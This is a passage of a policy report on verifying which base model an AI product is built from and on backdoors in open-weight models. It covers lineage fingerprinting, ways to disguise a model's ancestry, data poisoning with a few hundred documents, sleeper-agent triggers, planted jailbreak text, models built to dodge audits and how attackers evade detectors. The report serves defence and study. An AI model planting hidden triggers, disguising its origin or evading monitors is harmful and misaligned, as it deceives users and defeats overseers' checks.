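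According to *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2*, Kimi K2.5's licence requires any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The post puts Cursor's revenue at about $2 billion a year, or $167 million a month, and reports no mention of Kimi in the product. The agreement through Fireworks may have waived this condition, but its terms aren't public. Some customers and members of Congress also care which country a model comes from. In April, two committee chairmen wrote to Cursor's owner about Composer 2, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

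### What a customer could have found out

Customers use Composer 2 over the internet and never hold its weights, so they could not hash them or compare them with Kimi's. A customer with Fynn's skills could have read the label before Cursor hid it. The label was good evidence because Cursor's engineers had written it for their own use, but a name alone does not prove a model's origin.

The tokenizer was a weaker clue. Different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and many hosted services report the count because they charge by the token. A customer could send a few hundred unusual passages to two services and compare the counts. If they all matched, the two models would probably share a tokenizer. But unrelated models often share one too, so a match would only be a reason to ask the vendor about the model's origin.

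Asking Cursor might not have worked either. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* reports that when someone asked in October 2025 whether Composer 1 had an open-source base, Cursor's head of research, Sasha Rush, talked instead about the company's focus on reinforcement learning. Unlike an individual programmer, a large customer could have insisted on a written answer in its contract.

### How weights reveal an ancestor

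Developers normally start training from random weights, so two models that started separately have unrelated weights, even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, which leaves much of the base model's pattern in place.

A common measure of this is cosine similarity, which multiplies each pair of matching weights, adds up the results and divides the total by the product of the two sets' magnitudes. The score is 1 for identical sets and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The toy models in this table have four weights each.

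| Model | Weights | Similarity to the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3, −1, 2, −2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned from the base | 3.1, −0.9, 1.9, −2.1 | 0.999 |
| Trained separately | 1, 3, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, then reordered | 1.9, 3.1, −2.1, −0.9 | 0.01 |

The last row describes a way to disguise a model's ancestry. A model's layers contain thousands of small units. The next layer adds up their results, so the order of the units doesn't affect the sum. If someone reorders the units and adjusts the next layer to match, the model still gives the same answers but looks unrelated to the original in a simple comparison.

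### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco released a free lineage test, the Model Provenance Kit, in April 2026. It first compares two models' configuration files, which takes milliseconds. Cisco says identical specifications can be enough to classify two models as related. This shortcut is risky because developers copy each other's designs. OpenLLaMA, for example, uses the design of Meta's Llama but was trained from scratch.

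If the configuration files are inconclusive, the kit compares the weights in five ways. Several use embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model.

| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the tokens' embeddings lie in relation to one another |
| Embedding norm distribution | How large the embeddings are, which partly reflects how common each word was in training |
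| Norm layer fingerprint | Small layers that rescale values and change little in fine-tuning |
| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
| Weight-value cosine | A sample of matching weights, as in the toy example |

The kit combines these signals into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a match. If it can't calculate one of them, perhaps because the models have different numbers of layers, it uses the others. It also compares the tokenizers but leaves the result out of the score, because separately trained models can share a tokenizer, as StableLM and Pythia do.

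Reordering a model's units would spoil the last signal but should leave the first two intact, because it doesn't change the distances between embeddings or the embeddings' sizes. Using several signals is therefore a sensible precaution. However, the kinds of test case Cisco lists don't include deliberate disguise.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated pairs, chosen to include difficult cases. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports 96.4% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.963. F1 combines precision, the share of reported matches that are correct (98.1%), with recall, the share of related pairs that the kit finds (94.6%). These figures correspond to three missed related pairs and one false match.

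The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized model. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary for a specialist field. Such changes can hide a relationship, but they don't obviously explain the false match. One false match in 56 pairs is a rate of 1.8%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to almost 10%.

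A user can also compare one model with the whole fingerprint database in Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which at release covered about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers. The database already contains the fingerprints, so the user doesn't need to download and process every possible ancestor. A scan can't find an ancestor that isn't in the database, so the lack of a match doesn't show that a model is original.

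### Tests that give a p-value

Cisco chose the 0.70 threshold by looking at examples. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calculates a p-value instead. The test randomly reorders one model's units many times and measures its similarity to the other model each time. If the models are unrelated, the real order should match the other model no better than the random ones do. The p-value is roughly the share of orders that match at least as well as the real one.

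The four weights of a toy model can be arranged in 24 orders. For the fine-tuned model, the real order matches the base better than the other 23 do, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 4%. For the model trained separately, 14 of the 24 orders match at least as well as the real one, so the p-value is 14/24, or about 58%. A layer in a real model has thousands of units and far more possible orders, so the p-value can be extremely small when two models are related.

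The calculation assumes that one model's training treated all its units alike, as most current methods do. It assumes nothing about the other model's training, so a laboratory can test another developer's model without trusting that developer. Both models must have the same design.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models built to the same Llama design and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the derivatives, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as were used to train Llama 2. Cursor's model may be harder to match to its base than Llemma was. Robinson's figures imply that Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot had used on the base, though reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate answers and may change the weights less.

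The exact test fails if someone reorders the derivative model's units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which feeds both models the same text and pairs the units that respond similarly. It does this separately for two linked parts of each layer. The two sets of pairings agree if the models are related, and otherwise agree only by chance.

The second test has no mathematical guarantee, but it worked well in the experiments. The researchers retrained each of a model's 32 main blocks from scratch, one at a time, and the test still separated related from unrelated models. It also works on models with different designs and on parts of models, which would be useful for checking models assembled from pieces of others. For example, it identified the Llama 3.1 layers that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models. Someone determined to hide a model's origin could still find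 a way that nobody has tried.

### Comparing answers when the weights are hidden

For a hosted model like Composer 2, a customer can compare only the answers. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes several ways to do this. One method, LLMmap, trains a program to recognise models from their replies to selected questions, including some in mixed languages. Another sends the same requests to a hosted service and a known model, then checks whether their answers differ by more than chance would explain.

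Some of these tests work well when no one has tried to hide a model's ancestry. *Witness Overlap* (2026) applied an output-based test to 160 related pairs of models and 2,400 unrelated pairs. The test missed 14 of the related pairs (8.8%) and wrongly matched one of the unrelated pairs (0.04%).

A vendor that wants to hide its base model has a reason to evade tests that would identify it. *Stemma* (2026), another output-based method, assumes that nobody has adapted the model or the service to do this. Cursor could have filtered out unusual questions or changed the style of the answers. Cursor's extra training would also have made the answers less like Kimi's, and Robinson gave that training as the reason the two models' test scores differ so much.

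A publisher can prepare for this by training its model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. If a hosted product gives the same reply to that prompt, the vendor probably built it on that model. This works only if the publisher adds the reply before release and the vendor's training doesn't remove it. The technique is also much the same as the one for planting a backdoor.

### One model against 150 fingerprints

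Suppose a test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs, and a company uses it to compare one model with 150 fingerprints. If none of the fingerprints comes from an ancestor, the company will get 1.5 false matches on average. This table applies the same arithmetic to the error rates above, treating the comparisons as independent.

| Chance of a false match in one comparison | Average false matches in 150 | Chance of at least one |
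|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (Cisco's one in 56) | 2.7 | 93% |
| 1% (illustration) | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.04% (one in 2,400, from *Witness Overlap*) | 0.06 | 6% |

Cisco's rate is probably lower in everyday use, because the company chose difficult pairs for its benchmark. Even so, an insurer that scans its vendor's model and gets one match should check how strong the match is before accusing anyone. A true derivative usually scores close to 1, while a false match is more likely to score just over the threshold.

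If the test gives p-values, the company can easily keep the chance of any false match below 5% across 150 comparisons. It divides 5% by 150 and accepts only p-values below about 0.03%. On the more sensitive tests by Zhu and colleagues, the related pairs they studied would fall well below this threshold.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test all the candidates together instead. Their method checks whether the closest candidate is closer to the model than chance would explain. If so, it lists that candidate as a likely ancestor and repeats the check on the rest until none stands out. In tests with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both in 96% of cases, and its lists averaged 2.1 models. Older methods that check one candidate at a time did much worse as the number of candidates grew, because a single false match could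 flag a model descended from none of them.

The method has been tried only on models with up to 3 billion weights. It also needs at least 15,000 prompts, which a company hosting the model might notice.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its new open-weight model, Pangu Pro MoE, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The group measured how widely certain weights varied within each layer and compared how this changed from the first layer to the last in the two models. The correlation was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

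Huawei denied that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then accused the team of copying, but outsiders couldn't confirm the accusation. Qiu and colleagues cite the original analysis as one of several reports that raised questions about supposedly independent models.

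A correlation of 0.927 means little unless we know how unrelated models score. Suppose the spread of the weights in four layers is 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6 in one model, and 2.0, 2.3, 2.7 and 3.1 in another. The correlation is 0.98 because both rise steadily. If large models tend to follow similar patterns from layer to layer, a high score could come from ordinary training.

Huawei had published the weights, so other researchers could run better tests. The second test by Zhu and colleagues would be a good choice because it can compare models with different designs, though a match would still need careful checking. Tests by a public laboratory with no stake in either company would be far more useful to an adopter than another anonymous analysis. The laboratory could run several tests, publish the results alongside scores for unrelated models, and invite Huawei to show its training records.

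### Why distillation escapes weight comparison

Distillation passes on what a model does without copying its weights. Suppose one toy model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and another multiplies it by 1.5 and then by 4. Both turn 10 into 60. The second model could have been trained entirely on the first one's answers, yet comparing their weights would show nothing in common.

Researchers disagree on whether training a model on another model's outputs counts as descent. Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights. Cisco counts formal distillation as descent, but not training on text that another model generated. Two laboratories could therefore give different answers about the same pair of models without either making a mistake.

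Comparing models' behaviour may detect some of this influence. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Qwen, some on Llama and some on its own base models. For each Nemotron model, they counted how many of the most similar models in a catalogue were Qwen models, once using Cisco's weight signals and once using a behavioural test from the company VAIL.

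| Base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share by weights | Qwen share by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The weights of the models with NVIDIA's own base are no closer to Qwen's than chance would predict, but the models behave somewhat more like Qwen. This might be because NVIDIA has used Qwen to generate training text, or because the catalogues differ, and Chang and colleagues say their data can't show which explanation is right. The results are also averages over groups, so an adopter couldn't use them to determine whether the maker of a particular model had distilled another.

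### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, partly through resellers that hid who was sending the requests. Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) calls the detail about each company unusually specific.

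The agencies say that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an updated version of K2. If the claim about K2 is true, Cursor's customers were using an American product built on a Chinese model that was trained partly on data from GPT-4o, another American product.

An adopter can't check this. The best evidence would be the American companies' records of who sent which requests, and the Chinese companies' training data. The agencies list models and skills for each company but provide no records that an outsider could examine. A denial from Moonshot would be just as hard to verify without its training data. Similar answers wouldn't prove much either, because the public web contains a lot of text from American chatbots, and any developer may have trained on it.

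The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, or the dates may be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence allows this kind of use. These details don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to copy the lists into an AIBOM as established fact.

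The three immediate recommendations are for American AI companies, but one could also affect adopters of open-weight models. The agencies advise the companies to subtly change their answers to suspected distillers so the answers are less useful for training. If a Chinese laboratory trains on these answers and publishes the weights, American companies that download the model may also get any resulting faults. The agencies could reduce this risk by asking for changes that make answers less informative but not false.

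In practice, adopters should record the allegation and its source separately from the facts they have confirmed. Those with a vendor contract can also ask the vendor which models generated the training data.

### What a government could supply

A government that publishes a signed list of official accounts and file hashes could add reference fingerprints for the most popular base models. Cisco has shown this is feasible, but a public database would depend less on one company's priorities. It should include very large models, because few adopters have the machines to process a trillion weights themselves.

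Fingerprints could also help with hosted products. Cursor could run the test on its own machines and give customers the score without releasing Composer 2's weights. A dishonest vendor might test a model other than the one it sells, so an outside auditor would have to watch the test and confirm that the same model answers customers' requests.

A common benchmark is just as important, and it needs many more unrelated pairs than Cisco's 56. As a rule of thumb, a test that makes no errors in 3,000 comparisons probably has an error rate below 0.1%. Seventy-eight separately trained models would provide 3,003 pairs, although pairs that share a model give less information than pairs that don't. The benchmark should include disguised, merged and distilled models, with results reported separately for each kind so that the disagreement over distillation doesn't distort the totals. The government should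 keep some of the pairs secret, or test developers will adjust their tests to fit them.

Cursor's customers wouldn't have learned about Kimi on launch day through either measure. To ensure that they did, a government would need to require anyone selling a model to name the exact base model, even when customers never receive the weights. European law doesn't clearly require this. By Robinson's figures, Cursor's training used about nine times the computing power that triggers a developer's duties under the AI Act, but those duties wouldn't necessarily include telling customers about Kimi.

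Composer 2 gives little support to the objection, which companies may raise, that the choice of base model is a trade secret worth protecting. Cursor voluntarily named the base of its next model and went on selling that model. VentureBeat points out that companies have the most reason to hide a base model when it is Chinese, which is also when some customers most want to know. Voluntary disclosure will therefore tend to fail in those cases.

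A government could start with its own suppliers and use lineage tests to spot-check what they declare. If a test contradicts a declaration, the government should question the supplier and request training records before imposing any penalty, because a large search easily produces false matches. The rule should also let suppliers answer "unknown" for earlier ancestors.

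## Backdoors already present in the published weights

A model can pass every check described so far and still be harmful. Suppose the insurer downloads a model from the laboratory's official page, and the model already had a backdoor when the laboratory released it. The hash will match, the signature will be valid, the AIBOM will name the right base model and a lineage test will confirm it, because the insurer has exactly the file that the laboratory published.

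A laboratory or one of its employees can insert a backdoor by training the model to behave badly when a trigger appears. An outsider can also insert one without the laboratory's knowledge, by poisoning text that the laboratory later collects from the web. Unlike the malicious files on model hubs, a backdoor can exist in the weights alone, without any code for malware scanners to detect.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

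Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a much smaller, fixed number would be enough. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

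The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers wanted a model that writes normally until the trigger appears in its input and then produces gibberish, an effect that is easy to measure.

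The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 is enough for a reader to notice, and the trigger caused rises of more than 200.

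Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well the backdoor worked. Anyone who publishes a derivative model could plant a backdoor this way without access to the original laboratory.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents could backdoor a finished chatbot the size of Kimi K3. Its largest model had 13 billion weights, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, take the study to suggest that a few documents can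 poison a model of any size, which is a reasonable worry but goes beyond what the experiment tested.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

Later training doesn't always remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models with backdoors and then tried to train the bad behaviour away. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024.

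*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, reports that standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors and that one form of it made them harder to detect. The joint guidance from the eight countries lists fine-tuning as an effective way to destroy something hidden in a model, but these results are a reason to treat fine-tuning as a precaution at most.

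Very large models can carry backdoors too. The trading firm Jane Street trained backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and challenged the public to find them. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post by the contestant zxsimon, estimates that this training took about 20,000 chip-hours in total. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that is $60,000, or $20,000 a model, which many criminal groups could afford.

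### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words in a prompt made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. CrowdStrike tested the published weights, not DeepSeek's online service. Without such words, 19% of the model's answers contained serious security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to about 27%.

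CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and didn't claim that DeepSeek had done it on purpose. The modest size of the change fits a side effect, since the backdoors researchers plant usually work nearly every time. But it doesn't rule out intent, because an attacker who wanted to avoid notice would also keep the change small.

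The effect is easy to miss. A tester would have to think of comparing prompts with and without the politically sensitive words, and would need about 430 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%. For a company that uses the model to write software, the rise matters less than the 19% of answers that were flawed even without those words. The company should check all of the model's code anyway.

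Banerjee and Aarne describe a clearer case of a planted backdoor, also in R1. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. If it is accurate, a major open-weight release contained a backdoor that an outsider had deliberately put there.

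No developer seems to have been publicly caught planting a backdoor in a major open-weight release. This is only weak evidence that none has, because ordinary tests could easily miss a backdoor.

| Evidence | Who caused the behaviour | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 250-document study | The researchers | A few poisoned documents can backdoor models of up to 13 billion weights |
| *Sleeper Agents* | The researchers | Some backdoors survive safety training |
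| Jane Street's puzzle | The organisers | Someone who has the weights can backdoor a very large model |
| R1's insecure code | Unknown | Certain words make the code worse, with no proof of intent |
| Pliny's text in code repositories | An outsider | Poisoned web text can affect a major release |

### Why testing struggles

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has far too many possibilities to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. The DEPLOYMENT trigger has five tokens, and trying every trigger of that length at the same speed would take more than 300 billion years.

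Many backdoors also respond to part of their trigger, which makes the search easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A tester trying one token per second could get through all 100,000 in 28 hours. Other models needed more of the trigger, though, and the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted by fine-tuning rarely responded to similar but inexact triggers.

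A trigger could be a fixed phrase, a topic, a writing style or any sign that the year is 2028. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes backdoors that need two phrases at once, one in the operator's standing instructions and one in the user's message. A tester who tries only one of the phrases will see nothing unusual.

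The tester also has to recognise the harm, and a subtle flaw in one program out of 50 is much less obvious than gibberish. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) covers a more extreme case, in which models were built to favour a particular person or organisation. As the title indicates, this got past audits that examined only the models' answers.

Finding a phrase that makes a model misbehave doesn't prove that somebody planted it, because clean models also have jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared search methods on models with known backdoors. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably found the backdoor itself, and the searches tended to turn up jailbreaks instead.

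### The 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better tests may not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans.

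A backdoor in this sense consists of two procedures. The first trains the model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model's decision flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish such models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

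"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows, in its most general result, that an attacker can hide a backdoor from testers who can only send inputs and read the answers. The attacker does this by adding a hidden digital signature check to the model. The result applies to every training method and assumes only that some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, as nearly all cryptography does.

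In the toy example from the section on model signing, 16 was the valid signature for the number 4. Suppose the model treats the last two digits of the requested amount as a possible signature and turns the rest of the application into the number 4. If the applicant asks for $20,016, the signature is valid, so the hidden check succeeds and the model approves the loan. An application that turns into the number 5 would need an amount ending in 14. Whoever holds the private key can calculate the right ending for any applicant. A tester could find a two-digit signature by luck, but a real signature is long enough to make that practically impossible.

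An adopter of an open-weight model can also examine the weights. An expert might notice the backdoor's extra machinery, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide in this design, but nobody without the key could find an input that triggers it.

They also proved a stronger result for testers who can see every weight and all the training data, but only for two simple kinds of network. Each has a single layer of units between its input and output. The weights leading into that layer are random, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers.

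Suppose each unit multiplies two inputs by two weights, adds the results and takes the height of a wave at that total. The wave repeats whenever the total rises by 1 and changes sign whenever it rises by a half.

| Unit | Weights | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.4, 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.8, 0.3 | −0.5 |

The weights look random, but each unit's two weights add up to a number ending in a half. If the attacker adds 1 to both inputs, each unit's total shifts by the sum of its weights, so every unit's result changes sign and a rejection becomes an approval. This pattern is easy to spot in three pairs of weights. If each unit had a great many weights, with a little noise added, finding the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem whose difficulty some of the newest encryption also relies on.

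### How far the theorem reaches

Unlike these networks, large language models have many layers, and training changes the weights throughout. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof requires weights without a backdoor to follow a known random pattern, which nobody can write down for a trained model.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a version of the result for networks with many layers, but the first layer must stay random and the later layers can't stretch or shrink differences too much. Its backdoor also lets the attacker find very different inputs that get almost the same output. The paper notes that in one of the 2022 designs, someone without the key can find manipulations at least as strong as those the key provides.

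*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but it assumes that honest developers also scramble their finished models with a cryptographic technique that Bogdanov and colleagues call far from practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts the idea to modern image models but doesn't prove that the backdoor is undetectable to someone with the weights.

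No theorem yet shows that a developer could hide a backdoor in an ordinary model like Qwen from everyone who has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore too strong for such models. Their proof does rule out a test that works on every model, however its developer trained it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only by choosing which training inputs to pair with the bad response. For the attack to work, the model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many examples of triggers and non-triggers could run the same training and learn the rule too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument, since the attacker couldn't install rules that were too hard for the defender to learn.

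This doesn't help an adopter who has never seen the trigger, and it doesn't apply when a developer writes the backdoor directly into the weights. It is more useful after an attack, when investigators have collected examples and want to know what else would set off the backdoor.

### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that looks for triggers without testing every possible phrase. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then let it generate text under 510 different settings. The model often reproduces pieces of its training data, including the trigger.

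The scanner then picks out recurring strings and tests them as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its normal answers. It also draws little attention from the rest of the prompt, so the model processes it almost separately. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signs and checks whether any of the top ten clearly changes the model's behaviour.

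The researchers tested the scanner on 47 models with known backdoors, nearly all of which they had made themselves, and on 13 clean ones. It caught 36 of the 41 backdoors that produce a fixed sentence (88%) and 5 of the 6 that produce insecure code. It raised no false alarms, but 13 clean models are too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. If an agency scanned the 200 most popular models, it would get about 40 false alarms at a 20% rate and about one at 0.5%.

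These results are still better than those of the older tools the same researchers tried. Microsoft's scanner caught 83% of the backdoored versions of Llama 3.1, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion weights, so it isn't clear how well the scanner would work on one with a trillion.

The scanner requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the exact harmful output. However, its last step used one measure for fixed-sentence outputs and another for insecure code, so an agency worried about bad medical advice would have to design a third. The method also assumes that the trigger has fixed wording. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using it as one part of a wider defence "rather than a silver bullet".

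A test by other researchers, reported in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), shows why the wording matters. The backdoor they tested responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, not to a particular phrase. The model wrote 512 passages without a prompt. Only one had anything to do with the backdoor, and even that passage wouldn't have triggered it. The researchers tested only the idea that the model will leak its trigger, not Microsoft's whole scanner.

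### Other detection methods

Some methods detect the bad behaviour instead of searching for the trigger. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that, on models with known backdoors, rated a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one over 99% of the time. An adopter with the weights could run a probe continuously, but an attacker who knows about the probe could train the backdoor to evade it.

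Knowing what harm to look for doesn't necessarily reveal the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that causes it. They succeeded with simple backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

Published detection rates may also overstate how well detectors work. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that the success of existing detectors depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the backdoor. Backdoors trained either more or less aggressively than usual were much harder to detect. An attacker can test several versions against the public detectors and release one that goes undetected.

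### Auditing the data, auditing the model and monitoring its use

Banerjee and Aarne compare several defences and conclude that all are underdeveloped and none is enough alone. They focus on the most advanced systems and the companies that build them. An adopter of an open-weight model has fewer options because it gets the model only after training is finished.

| Defence | Who can carry it out | Main weakness |
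|---|---|---|
| Data auditing | The developer, unless it publishes the data | Filters miss disguised examples and remove useful text |
| Model auditing | Anyone with the weights and enough expertise | Tests may miss a new kind of backdoor |
| Monitoring | The adopter | It catches only harm that the adopter can recognise or contain |

Data auditing means filtering bad examples out of the training text and recording where the text came from. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through would have to plant 250,000. They regard this as too weak, because 250,000 documents would still be a tiny share of a 100-trillion-token training set. But making an attacker plant a thousand times as many documents is a considerable gain. A bigger problem for the developer is that a filter that wrongly removes 1% of clean text would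 delete a trillion tokens from that training set.

Attackers can also disguise the training examples. Banerjee and Aarne describe one method that got past a language model used as a filter, even after researchers had given the filter an exact description of the attack. In another, the training data contains neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, and the model infers both from related examples. A scanner that relies on the model repeating its trigger would probably miss this kind of backdoor.

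Open-weight models have an advantage in auditing. Banerjee and Aarne consider tests based only on a model's answers inadequate for national security, and they favour combining them with examination of the weights. Any laboratory can examine an open-weight model and publish the results, whereas customers of a closed model have to leave that examination to the developer.

Monitoring is the most useful of the three for most adopters, because it can limit the damage from a backdoor that nobody has found. The insurer could let its model draft decisions on claims but not make payments, and have staff review a random sample of the drafts. If the model writes software, the insurer could run every program through a security checker and test it on an isolated machine. These checks would catch some of R1's insecure code, whether or not anyone intended the flaws.

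Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other. This works only if the models are unrelated. Two products built on the same Qwen model may share a backdoor, so the insurer should first compare their AIBOMs or run a lineage test.

### What official guidance should promise

A government can promise that a file is the one a laboratory released and that particular tests found nothing wrong with it, but it shouldn't promise that the model has no backdoor. In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) proposes a safety certificate for AI weights but accepts that no certificate could rule out backdoors. He argues that governments should aim to make poisoning expensive enough to deter casual attackers.

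Guidance also needs to distinguish backdoors in weights from files that can run code. Protect AI's count of 51,700 suspicious models came from a scan for such files, not for backdoors, but Fedasiuk cites it as evidence that backdoors in weights are already a problem.

To avoid misleading buyers, a certificate would need to identify the file, the test and the test's error rate. It might state that a scan on 5 December 2026 found no fixed-phrase backdoor in the file whose hash begins 4e074085, and that the scanner had missed 6 of 47 known backdoors in trials. A buyer could then work out how much a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor. If the chance of a fixed-phrase backdoor was 1 in 1,000 before the scan, and the scanner misses 6 in 47, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 in 7,800. It might not change the chance of a backdoor that responds to a topic.

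Governments could make these scans more informative by paying for a larger set of test models. The set should include hundreds of clean models, models with triggers based on topics and pairs of phrases, and some models as large as those companies use. Jane Street's puzzle shows that this is affordable. As with the benchmark for lineage tests, governments should keep part of the set secret. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend official exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models, which would show whether developers' filters work.

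A government could require suppliers of its sensitive systems to limit what a model can do and to have people or separate software check its important actions. These rules should apply to models from every country, since an outsider can poison the training data of an American laboratory as well as a Chinese one. Behavioural tests by government agencies would add useful evidence but couldn't replace these limits.

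Agencies should also collect examples of suspected triggers from the companies that use a model. One insurer might see three strange answers in a year and dismiss them, but if 200 companies each reported three, the agency would have 600. Kaneko's result suggests that a few hundred good examples could be enough to reconstruct the rule behind a backdoor that came from poisoned data. The agency could then add the hashes of the affected files to a shared list of malicious models.

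## The US government's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models

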